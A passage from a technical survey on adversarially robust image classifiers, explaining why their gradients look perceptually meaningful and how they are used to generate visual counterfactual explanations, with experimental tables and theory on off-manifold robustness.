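Here $p_t(x')$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the search budget, which limits how far the image may change. The standard algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the gradient and, if the step leaves the permitted region, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Adversarial training commonly uses the same algorithm with a smaller budget, which determines the changes the classifier learns to withstand.

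### Larger budgets than in training

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They first displayed the gradient of the loss as an image, with no processing except scaling and clipping extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

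They then searched for the image with the highest loss, moving away from the correct class without choosing a target class. The table shows their L2 budgets and, in the last column, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value if a search uses its whole budget.

| Data set | Training budget | Search budget | Typical change in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 0.08 |
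| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.10 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so anyone can see changes of this size. The standard networks had the same budgets, but their images looked like noisy copies of the originals, so the budget alone doesn't make the changes meaningful. The robust networks' images could often pass for members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues still call these images adversarial examples, but Freiesleben's definition excludes images that people would also assign to the new class.

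Tsipras and colleagues also blended each original $x$ with its altered version $x'$ by computing $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x'$ for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The intermediate images looked like plausible stages between two classes, whereas blending two unrelated photographs this way gives a double exposure. The difference is presumably because the altered image keeps the layout of the original. They noticed that GANs produce similar transitions and suspected a common cause, since adversarial training and GAN training both set a minimisation against a maximisation. The evidence in this part of their paper is all pictures, and they describe the gradient experiments as exploratory.

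### One classifier as an image generator

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the same procedure to generate and edit pictures. For each data set they trained one ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, against L2 changes. To generate a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry random image from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then adjusted the image over 60 steps to raise the class's score. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, but it produced recognisable pictures from many of its 1,000 classes.

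Santurkar and colleagues compared the robust classifier's pictures with those of BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time, on two measures. The Inception Score rises when a separate image classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The robust classifier scored 259 on ImageNet, compared with 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of such a classifier, and lower is better. The robust classifier did much worse on FID, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. They explain the discrepancy by noting that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks. The pictures may therefore have made the scoring network more confident than their appearance justified.

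The experiments closest to counterfactual explanation turn horses into zebras, apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones. A robust classifier learns to distinguish the two groups, and a search then edits the image to raise the other group's score, with a training budget of 5 and a search budget of 60. The edits mostly changed colour, texture or stripes. A classifier trained against L-infinity changes appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so turning a zebra into a horse did not give the expected result. Santurkar and colleagues count this as a failed translation, but it may have succeeded as an explanation because it exposed a cue that the classifier should not have relied on.

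Some of the search budgets were so large that they barely restricted changes to the image. In one demonstration on Restricted ImageNet, the L2 budget was 300, while the L2 distance between an all-black and an all-white image of that size is only 388. The resulting pictures show what the classifier associates with a class, but they may not stay close to the original photograph.

### Robustness from averaging over noise

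These results could have been a peculiarity of adversarial training. To check, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the experiments with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust in a different way. A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

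The noise level $\sigma$ controls how much the copies differ. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this averaging guarantees that if one class leads by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain L2 size can alter the prediction. In practice the average has to be estimated from a limited number of copies.

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added noise ($\sigma = 0.5$). At each step of the search, they made 20 noisy copies of the image and averaged the gradients of the target class's score across them. With an L2 budget of 40, the altered images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network. With the same budget, a standard network produced grainy versions of the original images.

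The pictures often lacked overall coherence. One meant to show a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Adding more noise reduced this problem. The search tended to produce a single object at $\sigma = 1$, whereas at $\sigma = 0.25$ it scattered features of the class across the image. But more noise also makes a smoothed classifier less accurate. The result supports the idea that robust classifiers in general have recognisable gradients, which researchers call perceptually aligned, though Kaur and colleagues did not settle why.

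### Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, designed a training method partly to produce counterfactuals. They wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, without help from a generative model. Ordinary adversarial training controls the classifier's behaviour near the training images, but the classifier can still be very confident about an image that shows none of its classes. A counterfactual search could therefore raise the probability of "cat" to nearly 1 before anything like a cat appears.

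Their method, RATIO, adds a second term to the adversarial training loss:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{in}} \left[ \max_{\|z - x\|_2 \leq \epsilon_i} L(y, f(z)) \right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}} \left[ \max_{\|z - x\|_2 \leq \epsilon_o} L(u, f(z)) \right]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training on labelled images. The right-hand term uses unrelated images, which the classifier should not label confidently. Its target $u$ gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability, $1/K$, and the inner maximisation searches for small changes that make the classifier confident. $L$ is the cross-entropy between the desired and predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the unrelated images.

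Augustin and colleagues tested RATIO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet. For the first three, they took the unrelated images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and set $\epsilon_o = 1$ and $\epsilon_i$ to 0.25 or 0.5. For Restricted ImageNet, they used images from the unused ImageNet classes, with $\epsilon_o = 7$ and $\epsilon_i$ of 1.75 or 3.5. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-50 by stochastic gradient descent for 220 passes through the data. Before each update, they ran seven attack steps on each labelled image and 20 to 40 on each unrelated image.

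The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The attacks could change each image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The last column gives the classifier's highest class probability, averaged over several sets of unrelated images.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Confidence on unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
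| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |
| RATIO, budget 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 31.9% |

RATIO with the smaller budget was as robust as adversarial training with the larger one and lost less accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO with a budget of 1.75 was 95.5% accurate, about one percentage point below the standard classifier. The drop was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4% even with the smaller budget.

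### A counterfactual search, step by step

One of the examples that Augustin and colleagues show is a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog that every one of their classifiers mislabelled. The counterfactual question is what would have to change for the classifier to recognise the dog. The search goes as follows:

1. Choose the target class "dog" and a budget, for instance an L2 distance of 3, and start from the original photograph.
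2. Compute the gradient of the "dog" probability with respect to all 3,072 pixel values.
3. Move the image a short way along the gradient.
4. Measure the total change from the original. If its length is 3.6, multiply the change by 3/3.6, or about 0.83, to bring it back to 3. Then set any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 500 times. Augustin and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
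6. Check that the classifier now predicts "dog", and run the search again with other budgets, so that a viewer can watch the features appear.

The search may miss the best image within the budget, because no efficient general method for finding it is known. Augustin and colleagues also ran the search towards the class the classifier wrongly predicted. The resulting image shows what would increase the classifier's confidence in that class, which can help a viewer see what it mistook the dog for.

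On CIFAR-10, the searches produced pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer, and class features were already visible at a budget of 1. But networks with ordinary adversarial training did almost as well as RATIO on these photographs. RATIO had a clearer advantage on house numbers. With training budgets of 0.25, RATIO and adversarial training were almost equally robust (64.8% and 63.0%), but the adversarially trained network's counterfactuals had many more visual defects. RATIO also did clearly better when a search started from an unrelated image, where the other robust networks became confident before strong class features had appeared.

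Augustin and colleagues judged all these images by eye. To avoid showing only the best, they included a random selection of 48 from the 70 CIFAR-10 test photographs that all their classifiers got wrong. Larger photographs were more difficult. On Restricted ImageNet, the new features were often misplaced or lay half-transparent on top of the old object, because the search used up its budget before they fully covered it.

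### Concentrating the change on the object

The L2 distance also lets a search spend part of its budget on the background. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found that this happened often with ImageNet photographs. The L1 distance has the opposite problem, since it changes a few pixels to unnatural, extreme colours. They propose a distance between the two:

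$$\|x' - x\|_{1.5} = \left( \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^{1.5} \right)^{1/1.5}$$

A linear score shows why this helps. If $w_i$ is the weight of pixel value $i$, the best change of a given $L_p$ size moves each value in proportion to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, as long as no value reaches 0 or 1. For L2 the exponent is 1, so a value with ten times the weight of another moves ten times as far. For L1.5 the exponent is 2, so it moves a hundred times as far. The change therefore goes mostly to the pixels that affect the score most, but not just to a handful of them. As $p$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and nearly all of the change goes to the pixel value with the largest weight.

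Step 4 of the search is easy for L2, because shrinking the change is enough, but there is no efficient way of doing the same for L1.5. Boreiko and colleagues avoid the problem with a method they call Auto-Frank-Wolfe. At each iteration $k$ it treats the classifier as linear and uses a formula based on the proportions above to find the best permitted image, $s^k$. It then moves part of the way there:

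$$x^{k+1} = (1 - \gamma^k)\, x^k + \gamma^k s^k, \qquad \gamma^k = \frac{M}{2 + \sqrt{k}}$$

Because the permitted region is convex, every point on the line between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search never has to move an image back into the region. $M$ starts at 2 and drops by a quarter whenever progress stalls. The search runs for 75 iterations from each of five random starting points and keeps the image with the highest target probability.

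The main experiments used an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been trained with L2 adversarial training and then fine-tuned to resist changes measured by several distances. In one example, the photograph showed a Samoyed and the target class was "Pomeranian", another fluffy breed of dog. The L2 search raised the target probability to 0.99 but changed mostly background, at an average distance of about 78 from the dog. The L1.5 search reached 0.94, with changes at an average distance of about 3 from the dog. The L1 search kept its changes on the dog but reached only 0.33.

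They also compared the three distances on 2,048 photographs in which the object was outlined, and asked 18 machine learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 other images. The overlap in the table is the area the object and the main changes share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Measure | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
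| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

L1.5 did better than L2 on realism and subtlety, and the two were practically equal on meaningful features. Boreiko and colleagues report that the first two differences are statistically significant. But their test appears to treat every judgement as independent, although the same 18 people made all of them, so the evidence is probably weaker than they report. Even with L1.5, participants considered fewer than two in five images realistic. Some targets were too far away to reach within the budget. For example, no distance gave a good result for turning a paddle into a bearskin hat.

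### Finding faults in the training data

Boreiko and colleagues also used the method to look for mistakes in what the classifier had learned. When the target was the apple class "Granny Smith", the counterfactuals repeatedly contained marks that resembled text. Almost none of the training photographs of this class contained ordinary text, so the researchers looked for watermarks. They found them in 90 of the 1,300 photographs, 53 of which were from the picture agency iStockphoto. Adding an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to a photograph of a bell pepper made the classifier label it "Granny Smith", with a probability of 0.65.

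A similar fault appeared for "white shark", and finding it did not require a photograph of one. A photograph of a coral reef gained a shark when the target class was "tiger shark", but only a grid-like pattern when it was "white shark". Many training photographs of white sharks include parts of the cage that protects the photographer.

### Stronger adversaries, digits and house prices

Senthilkumar (2024) tested whether counterfactuals become more realistic as networks become more robust. The study, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology titled *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, used MNIST digits and California Housing, a tabular data set with eight features. For each data set, Senthilkumar trained one standard network and three robust ones, using L-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. All were small networks with a single hidden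 layer.

The searches balanced closeness to the original against a term that favours inputs the network scores as typical of the target class. Half of them stopped as soon as the target's probability passed 0.5, just beyond the decision boundary. The others continued until the gradient had almost vanished or 1,000 steps had passed. Senthilkumar measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest neighbours among real examples of the target class, so lower values are better. Senthilkumar used a different distance measure for each data set, so values in the table can't be compared between data sets.

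| Training | Digits, accuracy | Digits, at the boundary | Digits, full search | Housing, accuracy | Housing, at the boundary | Housing, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 | 85.7% | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Budget 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 | 84.0% | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| Budget 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 | 81.0% | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| Budget 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 | 77.1% | 1.20 | 2.76 |

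For digits, the full search gave more plausible results with each increase in the training budget. At the boundary, every robust network did better than the standard one, but the differences among the robust networks were too small to be reliable. In both columns, the smallest training budget was enough to produce most of the improvement.

For housing, robustness helped at the boundary but made the full search worse. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the region the network rates as most typical of a class away from the real data. A small change to every pixel leaves a digit readable, but a change of the same size to a house's features may describe a different kind of house. Training a network to ignore such changes could make it less sensitive to real differences between houses, which would fit the large drop in accuracy. The study used only one small network design for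 each data set, so it can't show whether the contrast holds for tabular data in general.

### Accuracy and the choice of training norm

The loss of accuracy grows with the perturbation budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Tsipras and colleagues was 92.2% accurate. Training with L2 budgets of 0.08, 0.31 and 1.25 reduced this to 91.8%, 88.4% and 75.8%. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovered some of the accuracy but usually reduced robustness by a similar amount. They also found that when training data were scarce, particularly for MNIST digits, adversarial training made networks more accurate on unaltered images.

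Counterfactuals may not need larger training budgets. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five L2 budgets and found 0.1 too small for good counterfactuals. Budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar-looking images, and visual defects were more common with a budget of 1. The network with a budget of 0.25 was 90.8% accurate, compared with 80.6% for a budget of 1. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images from a classifier and a mask, uses a "quasi-robust" network, whose small training budget keeps it accurate.

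The distance used in training, called the training norm, also matters. The table shows ImageNet results from Boreiko and colleagues for networks of the same design. The FID values are averages over two kinds of search, one starting from ordinary test photographs and the other from images outside the normal data. The second kind is needed because a method that changes almost nothing gets an excellent FID on ordinary photographs.

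| Training | Accuracy | FID, L2 counterfactuals | FID, L1.5 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 40.1 | 29.8 |
| L2 | 57.9% | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| L-infinity | 62.4% | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| L2, then several norms | 57.5% | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| L-infinity, then several norms | 57.6% | 15.6 | 15.1 |

Training against L-infinity changes preserved more accuracy but gave clearly worse counterfactuals. One more epoch of training against several norms removed almost all of that disadvantage, but also the extra accuracy. Among the robust networks, L1.5 had a better FID than L2 only after training with several norms, so its advantage depends partly on the classifier.

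Robust accuracy is also an imperfect guide to image quality. On CIFAR-10, Boreiko and colleagues compared RATIO with the most robust L2 network then available. That network was more accurate under attack (81.7% versus 79.9%), but RATIO's L2 counterfactuals had a better average FID (19.1 versus 34.9; lower is better). Part of this gap may come from RATIO's training on unrelated images. Another network, trained only to give stable predictions under random noise, was 71.4% accurate under attack, yet its counterfactuals barely changed the picture and showed few features of the target class. This qualifies the result of Kaur and colleagues, though they averaged gradients over noisy copies, used larger images and allowed much larger changes.

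### Explaining a different classifier

All these counterfactuals describe the robust classifier that produced them. If a hospital or company already uses a standard classifier, training a robust copy creates a second model whose predictions can differ from the first's. In the experiments of Boreiko and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly and the main robust one 57.5%. Their predictions must therefore have differed on at least 18.5% of the images. Even when the predictions match, the two models can rely on different features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that standard classifiers rely on non-robust features, a counterfactual from a robust classifier will leave those features out.

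The robust model's counterfactuals can still suggest hypotheses to test on the standard model. For example, Boreiko and colleagues tested the effect of the iStockphoto watermark by adding it to test images and measuring precision, the share of images labelled "Granny Smith" that show a Granny Smith apple.

| Classifier | Precision without watermark | Precision with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
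| Standard ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7, trained with extra data | 90.3% | 68.3% |

Both of the other classifiers had the same fault, including EfficientNet-B7, which was 86.6% accurate overall and was also trained on a much larger private collection of images. The evidence for this comes from the watermark test, and the researchers used the counterfactual only to decide what to test. This approach can't find a fault that the robust classifier doesn't share. Other researchers have tried using a robust model's gradients to guide the search for counterfactuals on the standard classifier, which raises questions about whether the results are faithful to that classifier.

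An organisation could instead deploy the robust classifier, so that the explanations would describe the model that makes the decisions. That classifier would make more mistakes on ordinary images and take more computation to train, since seven attack steps per update require seven additional gradient computations. Senthilkumar gave up on convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, for this reason.

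### Robust accuracy and vision-language models

Robust accuracy has improved since the first of these experiments. On CIFAR-10 with L2 changes of 0.5, RATIO's 73.3% was the best result when the method first appeared in early 2020, and Boreiko and colleagues later measured the 81.7% mentioned above for a newer network. Attacks with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 are harder to withstand, and RATIO reached only 37.7% against them. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% on this test with much larger training runs. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Standard classifiers are close to 100% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so robust accuracy is still well below standard accuracy even on this small data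 set.

Researchers have also made robust versions of vision-language models, which connect images with text. The best-known vision-language model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on adversarial images, and language models that used the new encoder became more robust without further training. In principle, one could use such an encoder's gradients to change an image to match a written description instead of a fixed class.

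Some recent methods leave more of the work to a generative model. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) combines the two approaches by training a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, and reports better pictures than with a standard classifier as the guide. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* makes counterfactuals with a diffusion autoencoder that works from CLIP's features. It also measures sparsity differently from Boreiko and colleagues, by counting changed features instead of changed pixels. A separate network encodes both images as lists of $d$ features, and if $\Delta$ is the difference between the lists, the score is

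$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|\Delta\|_1 / \|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The score is 1 if a single feature changes and 0 if all of them change equally. An edit that recolours all the hair in a portrait can therefore still count as sparse if the encoder represents hair colour with only a few features.

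## Why the gradients of robust classifiers show recognisable features

Adversarial training encourages stable predictions and treats every direction in pixel space alike. It doesn't specify features such as ears or stripes, yet they appear in a robust classifier's gradients. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to what they call off-manifold robustness. They argue that robust training mostly removes a classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead away from realistic images, so the remaining gradient points along the data manifold.

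### Two classifiers for images of two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels. In realistic images the first can have any brightness from 0 to 1, but the second is always 0.5, so the data manifold is a straight line. Two classifiers have the scores

$$f_A(x) = x_1 + 10x_2 - 5.5, \qquad f_B(x) = x_1 + 0.1x_2 - 0.55$$

When $x_2 = 0.5$, both scores equal $x_1 - 0.5$. The classifiers therefore have equal scores on every realistic image, but their gradients are very different, and so are the smallest L2 changes that raise each score by 1.

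| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 10) | (1, 0.1) |
| Smallest change | (0.01, 0.099) | (0.99, 0.099) |
| Length of the change | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of the squared gradient that is off-manifold | 99% | 1% |

The change for A barely alters the first pixel, the only one that varies among realistic images. It works by giving the second pixel a brightness that no realistic image has, so it is an adversarial perturbation. The change for B turns the first pixel from almost black to almost white, which anyone can see.

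### Off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients

For real images the manifold is curved, so Srinivas and colleagues work with its tangent space, the set of directions in which one can move from an image $x$ without leaving the manifold at once. The matrix $P$ projects any change onto this space, and $P^\perp = I - P$ keeps only the off-manifold part. With random noise $u$, a score $f$ is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

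$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x + P^\perp u) - f(x)\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x + u) - f(x)\right)^2\right]} \leq \rho$$

A small $\rho$ means that the off-manifold part of the noise causes little of the change in the score. The gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree $\rho$ if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \leq \rho$$

This fraction is the off-manifold share in the table, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B.

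The two definitions are equivalent when the noise is very small. Write $g$ for the gradient and let $u$ follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. For small $\sigma$, the score changes by about $g^\top u$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g^\top u)^2\right] = \sigma^2\|g\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(g^\top P^\perp u)^2\right] = \sigma^2\|P^\perp g\|^2$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the alignment fraction, $\|P^\perp g\|^2 / \|g\|^2$. For larger noise, the equivalence also requires an assumption about how strongly the manifold curves.

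A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If the manifold has 128 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction has an off-manifold share of about 2,944/3,072, or 96%, so a gradient does not align with the manifold by chance. The theorem connects two descriptions of the same gradient, but it doesn't explain why robust training should produce a classifier like B.

### Why ordinary training leaves the gradient off the manifold

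Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that ordinary training can produce a network like A. They study a network with one hidden layer and training data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of training images, which also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting values, and the network responds to off-manifold changes for reasons unrelated to the data.

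If $d$ is the number of input values, $\ell$ the number of dimensions outside the subspace, and $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an image, the off-manifold gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

CIFAR-10 photographs fit the assumption only roughly, since 216 directions account for 95% of their variance. If they fit it exactly and half the units were active, the bound would be about 0.48. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues show that a single small off-manifold perturbation changes the predictions for many inputs. Starting with smaller weights or penalising large ones reduces the problem.

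The argument of Srinivas and colleagues about robust training is similar. One simple form of robust training adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2\,\right]$$

The classifier needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part eventually increases the classification loss $\ell(f(x), y)$. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not increase the loss. For example, replacing A with B cuts the squared gradient norm from 101 to 1.01 without changing the score of any realistic image. Any large further cut would make the classifier less sensitive to the first pixel.

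For linear models with a penalty on the weights, the result is exact, because the trained weights are a weighted sum of training images and have no off-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge they have no such proof for deep networks. Their theorem guarantees gradients that follow the manifold only for a network that is already more robust off the manifold than on it. Later papers sometimes describe the result more strongly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which uses robust networks to measure distances between images, cites it as a theoretical account of why such networks have gradients that follow the manifold.

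### What the best possible classifier responds to

A gradient along the data manifold could still point to something irrelevant, such as a different but equally realistic background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each class its true probability for the image. If all classes are equally common, that probability is

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)}$$

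where $p(x \mid i)$ is the density of images of class $i$ at $x$. Away from the manifold every density is zero and the formula becomes 0/0, so the classifier has no defined gradient there. To avoid this, they assume a slightly noisy version of the data distribution, like the one a diffusion model learns, which gives every point in pixel space some density.

They also assume that a mask can divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible. In photographs of cats and dogs on unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is the part of the data manifold along which only the signal varies.

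Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

The proof assumes that every gradient on the right side is tangent to the data manifold, so the left side is tangent too. For the distractor pixels, $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ is the same for every class. Since the probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to 1, the sum equals the term before it and the two cancel. The best possible classifier therefore has no gradient on the distractor, and its gradient lies on the signal manifold.

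The cancellation requires a stronger assumption than the definition provides. Suppose an image has two patches, each light or dark at random, and the class depends on whether they match. Either patch alone is independent of the class, so the definition allows the mask to discard one, but the best classifier uses both. The proof works if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

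The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a person would consider the signal relevant. If most cows in a data set stand on grass, the grass predicts the label and counts as signal. Srinivas and colleagues note that, for this reason, data sets with many varied classes may have no distractor. Useful non-robust features would also belong to the signal, although people can't see them. The added noise probably makes these faint patterns less predictive, but the theorem doesn't exclude them. The claim that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie on the signal manifold is a separate hypothesis, which Srinivas and colleagues tested by experiment.

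### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Nobody has the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so they used a diffusion model as a substitute. Such a model contains a denoiser $D(x, \sigma)$, which estimates the clean image behind a picture with noise of level $\sigma$. The direction in which the picture becomes more probable, known as the score of the distribution, is

$$\nabla \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

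They compared this direction with the classifier's gradient, displaying both as images and measuring their similarity with LPIPS. LPIPS compares how two images activate the classifier AlexNet, and it agrees fairly well with human judgements. Before making any comparisons, they chose $\sigma$ for the visual quality of the diffusion model's output, setting it to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

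For CIFAR-10 they also measured sensitivity on and off the manifold. They used an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each photograph. They then projected random noise into or out of that space, scaled it to a fixed size, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. They trained ResNet-18 networks in several ways, including gradient penalties and averaging over noise, with ten random seeds for each setting.

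All the methods showed the same pattern. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity at first stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply too. The similarity to the diffusion model's direction rose, peaked and then declined. The results fall into three regimes, illustrated here with two-pixel gradients that behave similarly.

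| Regime | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model | Two-pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher off the manifold than on it | High | Low | (1, 10) |
| Bayes-aligned | Lower off the manifold than on it | Still high | Highest | (1, 0.1) |
| Excessive | Low in both | Much lower | Lower again | (0.1, 0.01) |

With the gradient (0.1, 0.01), raising the score by 1 would take a change of length 10, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1. More robustness therefore doesn't always make a classifier easier to explain. This may be why Boreiko and colleagues found more visual defects in counterfactuals from networks with their largest training budget.

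To test the idea of a signal manifold, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, so they knew which pixels were the distractor. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This fits the theory, but a fixed letter is a much simpler distractor than the background of a photograph.

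### Training for aligned gradients directly

If alignment and robustness have a common cause, training for alignment should also make a classifier robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any altered images. They added a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla f_t(x),\, g(x, t)\right)\right]$$

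The cosine is 1 when the gradient for class $t$ has the same direction as a target gradient $g(x, t)$. The targets had to come from something other than a robust classifier, and there were two kinds. The simpler kind points from $x$ towards an image $r$ that represents class $t$, so that $g = r - x$. Here $r$ was an arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image nearest to $x$ in a limited set from the class. The other kind comes from diffusion models. Subtracting the score of images in general from the score of images of class $t$ gives an estimate of $\nabla \log p(t \mid x)$.

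The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 attack, 0.5 | L-infinity attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned, one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Aligned, nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
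| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Every kind of alignment gave substantial robustness to the L2 attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 to 15 percentage points. When Ganz and colleagues increased $\lambda$, the gradients looked more meaningful and the networks became more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment with the diffusion model was more accurate than L2 adversarial training on both unaltered images (74.8% against 55.0%) and attacked ones (66.0% against 46.0%). The diffusion model may have contributed information of its own, but alignment with class averages alone still gave 58.9% accuracy under attack.

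Aligning the gradient's direction may make a network robust because it also shortens the gradient, even though the cosine ignores length. In the two-pixel example, fitting the realistic images fixes the gradient's first entry at 1, so the gradient can turn towards the manifold only if its second entry shrinks, which makes it shorter. The result for one image per class fits this explanation. The difference between two unrelated photographs is hardly a sensible edit of either, but it does consist of realistic image content. Robustness may therefore depend more on removing the off-manifold part of the gradient than on whether a person would find the remaining direction meaningful.

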